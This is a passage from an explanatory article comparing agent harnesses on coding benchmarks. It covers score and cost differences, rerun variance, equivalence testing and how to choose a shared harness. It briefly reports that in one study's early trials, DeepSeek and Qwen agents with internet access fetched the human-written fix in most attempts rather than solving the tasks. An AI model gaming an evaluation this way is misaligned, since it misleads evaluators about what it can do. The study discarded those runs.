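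Much of the harness effect in that study came from runs that produced no answer. On calculations and patient records, the share of runs with a gradable answer differed by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced a gradable answer. Low scores in ZeroClaw were therefore often due to unfinished runs rather than poor calculation.

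When two leading models have nearly equal scores, a developer may gain more by improving the harness than by switching models. Replacing a much weaker model usually helps more than improving its harness, unless the current harness prevents the model from finishing its work.

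## When does changing the harness make little difference?

Researchers who compare complete, working agent harnesses on coding tasks often find average score differences of only a few percentage points. Several controlled studies from 2026 found no detectable difference in scores between a developer's own harness and a general-purpose one, or between an elaborate product and a program whose only tool is bash. Most of these studies were too small to rule out a modest effect, and some of their averages combine a gain on one model or kind of task with a loss on another. The harnesses often differed much more in cost than in score.

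### Developers' own harnesses against general ones

METR usually runs models in ReAct or Triframe. Some readers doubted its results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR checked whether those harnesses would do better by comparing time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

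METR used a bootstrap to estimate the role of chance, drawing many new samples from the existing results and repeating the comparison on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result is some evidence that Triframe is better, but neither difference is statistically significant. These percentages measure how consistently one harness beat the other, not by how much. A figure near 50% could come from two equally good harnesses or from a noisy comparison of two that differ.

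METR gave each model the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct, and Opus's performance in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the limit. METR therefore tested Opus in Claude Code again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result barely changed, so the token limit probably doesn't explain the tie.

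The comparison may still have slightly disadvantaged the products. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the stronger of its two harnesses for that model. The products are also designed for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report and offers of further help, although there was no user to read them. METR thinks extra prompting not to give up early could moderately improve both products' performance.

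In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) made a similar comparison on 80 programming tasks, most of them from private code. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task twice in Anthropic's Agent SDK and twice in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with models from many developers. GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's Codex kit and in deepagents. With Opus, Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5). With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness scored 1.25 points higher than deepagents (−4.4 to +6.9).

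The Opus result depends on whether slow runs count as failures. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed by then. In deepagents, 32 of Opus's 160 runs reached that limit, and 11 of them passed anyway. In Anthropic's harness, only one run reached it. Arjmandi originally planned to count such runs as failures. Under that rule, the deepagents score would fall from 50% to about 43%, and Anthropic's harness would lead by nearly 6 points. A lead of that size could still be due to chance, but it would matter to a user who needs the work within 20 minutes.

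The most recent figures come from a test run by Ramp, a business software company. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, November 2026) analyses Ramp's scores for 13 models, each tested in its native harness and in a generic one that offers only bash. The table shows the three models whose scores fell most in the generic harness and the three whose scores fell least. The index is a general measure of model ability from the company Artificial Analysis.

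| Model | Index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

All of these percentages are multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 attempts per score. If so, chance could easily explain Opus 5.5's gain but is unlikely to explain losses of nearly 10 points. Changing the harness therefore made little difference for some of Ramp's models and a considerable difference for others.

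### A harness change compared with a rerun

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice will usually solve a slightly different set each time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with this variation. They ran several models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes the first version of the study, which had five models. The revised version has seven, including Claude Opus 5.5.

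Liu and Han used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, which would each take a human more than an hour, and four models also attempted the other 447. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the human-written fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Liu and Han discarded those results.

Rerunning the 45 hardest tasks changed the outcome of a median of 13% of them. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. Many of these changes cancelled out, because some tasks went from failure to success and others from success to failure. Harnesses also showed no reliable advantage on particular tasks. For the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which, in both runs, one of two harnesses succeeded on a task and the other failed. The same harness succeeded both times in five of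 these cases, and the successful harness switched in the other seven. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a weak pattern, but a strong one would probably have been visible.

On the hardest tasks, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and two tied with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, Claude Code was 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The next table shows the pass rates on the larger set. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is from a rerun. The figures for Opus cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three harnesses.

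| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95.1% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 78.2% | 69.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93.1% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 79.3% | 71.5%, 70.3% |
| OpenCode | 93.4% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 70.1% | 66.6% |

In one study, Opus scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, but in Ramp's test it scored 3.4 points lower in its native harness. Neither result is a convincing reason to prefer one kind of harness for this model.

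A single run can suggest a harness effect that is not statistically significant when more runs are included, as happened with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the first run, its three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

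The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A limit on the length of a single reply seems to be part of the cause. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han ran 73 affected tasks twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That gain equals about 1.5 points on the full set and could be chance (*p* = 0.076), so most of the deficit remains unexplained.

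OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On the 45 hardest tasks, the model solved 27 in each of two OpenCode runs but only 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of 14 percentage points on average. A developer who had tested the harnesses only with Qwen3.8-27B would have rejected OpenCode.

Several other studies have found that the choice of model usually matters more than the harness. *SecProbe* (2026) tested coding agents on 353 security repairs in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and Terminus-2. DeepSeek-V4 Pro passed 23.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 24.9% in Terminus-2, while the best and worst combinations of model and harness were nearly 20 points apart. Scores changed with the harness, but the models ranked broadly the same in both. Liu and Han cite a similar result from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model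 and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

### What a five-point margin can show

A finding of "no significant difference" means only that the data are compatible with zero difference, and they may also be compatible with a large one. To demonstrate equivalence, researchers have to choose a margin, a difference small enough to ignore, and show that the true difference is very probably inside it. They usually check that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin, which leaves a 5% risk of error at each end.

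Liu and Han used a margin of 5 points in either direction. Four of their comparisons on the larger set show how the two tests can give different answers:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 90% interval | Includes zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | −1.8 | −4.7 to +1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: Claude Code minus OpenCode | +2.9 | −0.3 to +6.1 | Yes | No |
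| Claude Opus 5.5: Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 | No | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B: Claude Code minus OpenCode | +7.9 | +4.8 to +10.9 | No | No |

The first two rows both include zero, but only the first demonstrates equivalence. In the second, OpenCode could be as good as Claude Code or 6 points worse. In the third row, Claude Code is probably a little better for Opus, yet the difference is small enough to count as equivalent. (After a correction for the number of comparisons, it is no longer statistically significant.)

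Arjmandi's result for Opus 4.8 was closer to zero than any of these, at −1.25 points, but its interval runs from −10.0 to +7.5, so it clearly fails a five-point equivalence test. Arjmandi states that the study does not establish equivalence. METR's 50.7% doesn't establish it either, because METR set no equivalence margin.

The choice of margin also needs a justification. Liu and Han first set it at 10 points and reduced it to 5 after the larger set of runs had finished. A narrower margin makes equivalence harder to show, so the change did not help them reach their conclusion. But they chose 5 points because it was about the smallest difference their experiment could reliably detect, not because a difference that small is unimportant to users. Five points is 22 of the 445 tasks they could score. Opus 5.5 leads Sonnet 5.5 by 3 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Snorkel AI's leaderboard, and switching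 between two harnesses that are equivalent within 5 points could still reverse an order like that.

Across the four models on the larger set, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The two harnesses are therefore equivalent within 2 points on average. For each model separately, the data support equivalence within 5 points, but usually not within a smaller margin.

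Small sets of tasks are even less informative. Two runs on the 45 hardest tasks typically disagree on about six, and a paired test uses only those six. If the runs disagree on five tasks and all five favour one harness, the result is still not significant at the usual level. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, the test would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time, and no difference, however large, would have an 80% chance of being detected. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would have that chance.

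### Similar scores at different costs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found the largest gap in token use. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, with one attempt of up to 15 minutes at each of 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks. Qwen scored 48% in Goose and 50% in the other two harnesses, while MiniMax scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. MiniMax's 8-point gap has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. A breakdown of the same runs by how they ended has slightly fewer successes, which would make that gap 10 points.

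These scores may understate how much the harnesses differ in ordinary use, because Vats and Golev gave all three largely the same system prompt. However, Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit, and between 12% and 29% of its attempts lasted at least 40 turns.

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose: 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen, and 1.55 million against 37,000 with MiniMax. This ratio is doubtful, although Vats and Golev consider it robust, because Goose's counter probably omits much of the text that Goose sends repeatedly. With Qwen, Goose's total works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 per turn. A harness normally sends its instructions, tool descriptions and history with every call, and even mini-SWE-agent's first call contained about 1,400 tokens in Liu and Han's study. Vats and Golev had input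 and output counts for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, but only a single total from Goose. The ratio between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK was only 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

Arjmandi made and corrected an accounting error of this kind. Some software includes stored text from earlier calls in its count of input tokens, and some reports it separately. Arjmandi's program added the stored text to the deepagents count a second time, so 1,000 tokens could appear as 1,950. After the correction, deepagents with Opus cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness, and with GPT-5.5 it cost 1.2 times as much as OpenAI's. The Opus result is uncertain because 58 runs (33 in Anthropic's harness and 25 in deepagents) ended without a usage record. Depending on how much each harness spent in those runs, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so either harness could be the cheaper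 one.

Liu and Han calculated costs from each vendor's price list, counting new input, stored input and output separately. On the hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 3.2 times as much per attempt in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and 4.0 times as much in the rerun. It did not do detectably better in Claude Code, solving 41 of 90 tasks over two runs, compared with 36 in OpenCode. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

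Much of the difference in cost comes from text that the harness sends with every call. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions take up about 16,600 tokens, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. But the harness with the shortest prompt isn't always the cheapest, because a model may take more steps in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more. For other models, the choice of harness had little effect on cost. The gap between the most and least expensive harness was 8% for Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks and 3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set.

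Dickson also describes HarnessTax, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Arena. It tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and a small harness called Pi, on 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. Switching harnesses changed pass rates by a few points and costs several-fold. Large cost differences are therefore common, though a factor of 40 is probably exceptional or partly due to measurement error.

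### How small and large effects can both be real

Other studies that kept the model fixed have found gaps of 20 points or more between harnesses. Several explanations could account for why the average gaps here are small by comparison, and each fits some of the evidence.

Chance explains part of the disagreement. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, a company's own test, ran Kimi K3 in 12 harness configurations, 30 times in each. Pass rates ranged from 50.0% in OpenCode and Hermes to 66.7% in Codex. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, as it did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, 12 identical harnesses with 30 runs each would typically show a range of about 15 points. Runta's range of 16.7 points is hardly larger. (Its cost figures are also difficult to interpret. The median for Claude Code is $18.34 per task but $0.29 per successful task, although 63% of its runs succeeded.)

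*Zero2Repo* (2026), which tests agents on building 17 code repositories from scratch, has the same weakness. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 in one harness and 12 in another, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 and 11. Each gap is three tasks, or 18 percentage points. If those three were the only tasks on which the harnesses disagreed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven a quarter of the time. A small mistake can also turn a success into a failure, because an agent must pass every hidden test to solve a task. Of the 121 graded failures, 80 had passed at least 95% of the tests.

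Too few runs can also hide a real effect. Chance cannot explain the largest gaps, and a better explanation for many of them is that one harness kept the model from finishing its work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven harnesses with three models and found that success rates varied substantially. According to Liu and Han, one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal version of the adapter that connects it to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full version. Zhang and colleagues left features out of their weakest harness on purpose. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8-27B kept requesting a tool that Goose doesn't have.

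A harness can be competent with few features. mini-SWE-agent has one tool and never summarizes its history, yet in Liu and Han's study its scores were close to Claude Code's. With Qwen3.8-27B on the hardest tasks, the history outgrew the model's input limit in 11 of 45 attempts, but the model also failed most of those tasks in the other harnesses. Liu and Han also tested Claude Code without its editing tools and, separately, without the command line. Claude Opus 5's score stayed within one task of its usual result each time.

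Training might explain the losses of nearly 10 points in Ramp's test. Faulty harnesses don't, since other models did well there with only bash. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained further on transcripts from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. A model trained heavily in its developer's own product may likewise come to depend on that product's tools, though Ramp's scores don't show whether this happened.

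A model's strength may also affect how much the harness matters. In Ramp's data, models with a higher ability index tended to lose less in the generic harness (*p* = 0.051). But micjm tested for this pattern after noticing it in Ramp's chart, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. The index also accounts for only about 30% of the variation in losses. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly the same index, but one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8.

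Strong models can also appear insensitive to the harness because a test is too easy for them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on 642 tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest model. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored above 95% in every harness, so their scores had little room to differ. Of the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 depending on the harness, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, and Inkling solved 21 to 32. Inkling still varied most, but Kimi K3's gap grew to about 8 percentage points.

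The SWE-bench Verified scores that Guo and colleagues collected have a similar problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in Anthropic's own set-up. The scores were 64.9% and 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, and 76.8% and 80.9% in the row for Opus 4 and 4.5. The gap shrinks from 10.9 points to 7.8 and then 4.1, but this may exaggerate how much less the better models depended on the set-up, because they also had fewer failures left to fix. Anthropic's set-up reduced failures by 23%, 22% and 18% respectively, which is a much smaller decline.

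Whether the harness makes a difference can depend as much on the kind of task as on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the rest. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the same model's scores in all three harnesses were equivalent within 2 points. Tasks that required a new program may be an exception to Vats and Golev's near-ties. On those tasks, agents succeeded 69% of the time in OpenHands-SDK and 38% in each of the other two harnesses. That result comes from eight tasks in one of eight categories, so it justifies little more than another test.

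Differences between tasks can cancel out in an average, and Arjmandi's Opus result may be an example. On 61 tasks from code repositories, Opus scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents. On 19 problems from programming contests, it scored 23.7 points higher. The average, weighted by the number of tasks, is the reported −1.25 points:

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.25

When Arjmandi shuffled the labels "repository" and "contest" among the tasks, a contrast this strong appeared in only 0.3% of shuffles. But Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and other divisions were possible. The contest result also comes from only 19 tasks, and its interval runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points. GPT-5.5's results don't test the pattern, because it solved every contest problem in both harnesses. If the pattern is real, the average difference is near zero only because of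 this particular mix of tasks. With equal numbers of both kinds, Anthropic's harness would have led by about 7 points.

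## Should every model be tested in the same harness?

The answer depends on what the score has to show. A shared harness suits comparisons between models. To compare products, an evaluator has to run each one with its own harness, as customers do. One agent demonstrating a capability, in any harness, is enough to show that the capability exists. Failure in one harness can't rule it out, because the model might succeed in a better one.

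*“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The four-point difference is evidence about the models if both ran in the same set-up, but about two complete systems if each ran in an agent that its developers had optimized separately. In the second case, the better system may contain the weaker model.

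### What belongs to the candidate?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues ask evaluators to make two decisions before running anything. The first, the *candidate boundary*, is what they are comparing and which components it includes. The second, the *condition policy*, is whether everything outside that boundary stays the same or varies over a list announced in advance. Any other difference that matters is a confound. The table applies their rule to the parts of an evaluation.

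| Component | If the candidate is a model | If the candidate is a complete agent |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and planning routine | Shared | May differ |
| Sampling settings | Shared | May differ |
| Memory and summaries of old messages | Shared | May differ |
| Reading, repairing and retrying tool requests | Shared | May differ |
| Tools and outside services | Shared | May differ if declared part of the agent |
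| Answer format that the benchmark requires | Shared | Shared |
| Tasks, environment, grader and resource budget | Shared | Shared |

A better method of summarizing old messages is a real improvement when an evaluation tests agents, but it confounds a comparison of models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compare this with motor racing. A test bench measures the engine alone, while a lap time also depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy, so a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better.

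A shared harness need not describe tools identically to every model. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls makes developers mark every parameter as required, so an optional parameter must accept an empty value instead. Google's Gemini supports only part of the standard for describing tools. The same tool may therefore need two descriptions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues allow this if the descriptions match in meaning and the evaluator fixes and discloses the rules for translating between them. One description could still be easier for a model to follow than the other, so the evaluator still has to use some judgement.

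Whether the candidate is a model or a complete agent also determines what a robustness test can show. Changing the system prompt can test whether a model's score is stable, but not whether a complete agent's score is, because an agent with a new prompt is a different candidate.

### One harness for every model

In a fixed-harness comparison, every model runs in the same agent harness. SWE-bench shows this comparison by default for its Verified results, using mini-SWE-agent as the harness. The maintainers make general fixes and clarify the prompt, but they don't tune the harness to raise scores. Their full leaderboard also accepts other systems, including some that make several attempts and review them. In the common harness, the maintainers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, through the 1.x releases. Since version 2.0 they have left it unset, so it depends on the companies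 that serve the models.

The Terminal-Bench team built its own common harness, Terminus, because it considered products such as Claude Code and Codex poorly suited to comparing models. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) explains that some products stop to ask a user for approval, and that developers may have designed the products around their own models. The products also run inside the task's container, where a broken network or a missing package can disable the agent. Terminus runs outside the container and has one tool, a terminal session to which it sends keystrokes.

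Harbor's *Terminus-2* describes the harness's current version as a "neutral test bed". Even if its designers had no particular model in mind, their choices could suit some models better than others. For example, when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain in the context window, Terminus-2 has the model summarize its history. In a second call, the model gets only the summary and asks what is missing. In a third, it answers those questions from the full history. Bad summaries will hurt a model's performance in Terminus-2, but not in mini-SWE-agent, which never summarizes. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, also found that Terminus-2 leads models through planning, execution and completion without a built-in step for checking and correcting the work. GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

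A harness rule that applies to every model can mostly affect one of them. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. One harness, OpenHands, stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was sending an edit request without the text to insert. In one run, Kimi had finished designing its solution, but it sent the same malformed request four times, and OpenHands ended the attempt before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

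Training can also give some models an advantage in a common harness. In *CoTrace* (2026), researchers developed a harness and a model together and tested three versions of the model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. In the mini-SWE-agent harness, the version trained on worked examples solved 24.7%, about ten percentage points less than either of the others. In the harness developed with the model, the same version solved 35.0%. Much of the gain came from a drop in attempts that ended without a patch, from 155 to 64.

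*DCAS* (2026) found that each of four further-trained open models did worse in at least one harness that its training had not included. It attributes the losses to training, but the models' scores also varied across harnesses before the further training. Qwen3-32B, for example, ranged from 29.0% to 8.0% across the four harnesses. Training on a mixture of formats didn't solve the problem.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues reply that a common harness need not be neutral, as long as the claim names the harness. "Model 1 beats Model 2 in mini-SWE-agent" is true even if Model 2 would win in another harness. This defence is sound for the narrow claim, and a developer choosing a model for an existing agent needs that kind of comparison. But it doesn't justify the claim that "Model 1 is the better coder", which readers are likely to take from the leaderboard.

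That broader headline may still be correct, because many rankings stay the same when the harness changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks. All three ran in Claude Code, in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenCode, and their order was the same each time. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but evidence of this kind would justify dropping "in this harness" from a claim.

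Evaluators can also use test results to choose the common harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measures how close each model comes, in a given harness, to its own best result across harnesses. OpenCode had the highest average on this measure, with similar values for all three models. It would therefore be a reasonable common harness for those models, though evaluators must first test several harnesses to choose this way.

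A common harness also needs repairs over time. Zhu, Sun and colleagues suggest running a few of the same models in both the old and new versions. If all the scores move by about the same amount and the models stay in the same order, the two sets of results can form one series. Otherwise the new version needs its own ranking.

### Each model in its developer's harness

In a native-harness comparison, each model runs in the harness that its developer built or tuned for it, so the score measures the model and harness together. If Codex with GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 under the same external rules, a customer has a reason to prefer Codex, but can't tell from the result whether OpenAI has the better model or the better harness.

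Some developers prefer native harnesses because they expect each model to perform best in its own. The evidence for this is mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5 scored highest with Claude Code on two benchmarks, but on the third, a set of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, it scored 7.9 percentage points higher with OpenHands, a difference of only five tasks. GPT-6 Astra never scored highest with Codex. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the native harnesses because each is compared with the best of four alternatives, and the highest of four noisy scores is usually partly luck.

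*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing native harnesses against one shared harness at a time. Its tasks are unusual because the models must improve other agents' harnesses. Native harnesses won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode and 6 of 20 with mini-SWE-agent. They did better on GAIA for most models, but on BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark with a fixed set of documents, mini-SWE-agent beat them for all five models. A native harness is therefore the right choice for testing a product, but it doesn't reliably produce a model's highest score.

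Tuning a harness to its model can bring large gains. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a system that uses a few hundred training attempts to build a harness for a particular model, and tests the resulting harnesses on SEC-bench, a software security benchmark. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points in the harness built for it and 24.5 points in one built for another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B. The Muse-Glimmer harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 12.2 points, so testing all three models in that harness would have put GPT-OSS-120B at a disadvantage.

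Some of the gain from tuning a harness may come from tricks that help only on the benchmark, as with an automated search for a better harness. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the final tasks hidden and giving every developer the same number of tuning attempts. Some differences in engineering effort will remain and confound comparisons of models, but customers benefit from that effort if the gains carry over to their own work.

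### Several models in several harnesses

A factorial comparison runs every model in every harness. Zhang and colleagues consider two models in two harnesses the smallest valid comparison, with the same tasks, environment, grading, API settings and stopping rules. The harnesses must differ in a way that could plausibly affect the results, such as how they recover from errors. Evaluators can then check whether a model's lead depends on the harness and whether a better harness helps both models.

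Suppose that two invented models have these pass rates, in percent:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70 | 58 | 64 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Average | 65 | 62 | 63.5 |

Model 1 leads by 10 points in X and trails by 8 in Y. The interaction is the difference between those two gaps:

(70 − 60) − (58 − 66) = 10 − (−8) = 18 points

If the two models responded equally to a change of harness, the interaction would be zero. Model 1 averages 0.5 points above the overall mean of 63.5, and harness X averages 1.5 points above it. Without an interaction, Model 1 would score 63.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 65.5 in X. It actually scores 70, and the extra 4.5 points are the γ term in the formula that separates model, harness and interaction effects. Each of the four scores is 4.5 points above or below its prediction. The interaction accounts for 89% of the variance among the scores,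 the harness for 10% and the model for 1%.

Model 1's one-point lead on average is a poor guide to choosing a model, because Model 1 is better in harness X and Model 2 is better in Y. An interaction of 18 points doesn't always mean that the ranking reverses, since Model 1 could lead by 20 points in X and by 2 in Y. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of reversals as well as the size of the interaction.

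An interaction is harder to measure than a simple lead because it combines the errors of four scores rather than two. If each score came from 100 separate tasks, the 18-point interaction would have a standard error of about 9.6 points, and its 95% confidence interval would include zero. With 500 tasks per score, the standard error would be about 4.3 points, and the interval would run from roughly 10 to 26 points.

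Li and colleagues found a larger interaction on Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the 63 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 and 38, respectively. Claude therefore led by 7.9 percentage points in OpenHands but trailed by 30.2 in Pi, an interaction of 38.1 points. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 12 points. Li and colleagues highlighted this pair of harnesses after seeing the results, but an interaction this large is still unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal is less certain, because Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck and the two models may be equally good there.

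Judging from the run records, one cause may be that Pi's command line has no default time limit. On two of the benchmarks, 34 runs hung on their final command. GPT set its own time limits on most commands in Pi, so a default limit might help other models more than GPT and reduce the interaction.

Li and colleagues' grid also shows how hard it is to keep everything else equal. They assembled the openJiuwen harness from parts of a software framework, and on two benchmarks they had it tell the model how much time remained. Kimi K3 scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. The time reminders may have helped on two of them, but they can't explain the 6.9-point lead on the third, which had none.

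The main objection to grids is their cost. Li and colleagues' figures imply that a single attempt at each of the 63 tasks in Pi cost about $290 with GPT-6 Astra and about $1,280 with Claude Opus 5. Repeating the runs multiplies that cost, and Liu and Han point out that earlier studies ran each combination of model and harness only once or twice. If a grid has only one overall score for each combination, its interaction term also includes chance variation.

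Shi and colleagues used a cheaper design to test eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model only in Terminus-2 and its developer's harness. These 16 combinations cost more than $300,000 to test, and running all eight models in all four harnesses would have doubled their number. The data include a complete grid for the three Claude models in Claude Code and Terminus-2, but no Claude model ran in Codex. They found that the model mattered much more than the harness, but the models they compared varied widely, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6.

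Many purposes don't require testing every model in every harness. An evaluator who has ranked models in one harness could rerun the top few in a very different one. If the order holds, the evaluator can trust the ranking more, and if it changes, the evaluator knows where to test further.

### How much of the task should the harness do?

A shared harness can make models look equal by doing the difficult work for them. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this when they audited ComtradeBench in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The benchmark requires an agent to download pages of simulated trade records, try again after errors, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the rest. In the original harness, Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script with no language model scored 96.8.

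Zhang, Motaali and colleagues define three levels according to who makes the decisions:

- At L0, the harness retries failed downloads, removes unwanted rows and submits the result. The model only fills in a few blanks, such as which query to run.
- At L1, the harness goes through the pages and writes the final file. The model decides whether to retry or skip after an error.
- At L2, the model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records and submitting them.

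A separate fault was that the original grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's description of its own work, so invented records received the same score, 0.987, as correct ones. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues wrote a second grader that compares the submission with the true records. It uses the F1 score, which is 1 only if the agent submits every correct record and nothing else.

They then combined both harness levels with both graders on the task that tests duplicates, running each model five times at each level. The table shows four of the seven models.

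| Model | L0, original grader | L0, F1 | L2, original grader | L2, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

At L0, all seven models submitted exactly the same data, so a better grader couldn't have told them apart. At L2 their submissions differed, but the original grader took marks off GPT-5 even though all its records were correct, and gave Llama more than half the marks for submissions with no correct records. The evaluators had to change both the harness and the grader to get a meaningful comparison.

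L2 isn't necessarily the fairest level. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted nothing usable at L2, so its score of zero there partly reflects the clerical work of writing out a long list. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues excluded one task that needed 750 rows, more than a model could submit at once. L1 was meant to isolate a single decision, but it was uninformative because no model chose to skip in any of 120 runs. All these results come from one artificial kind of data work.

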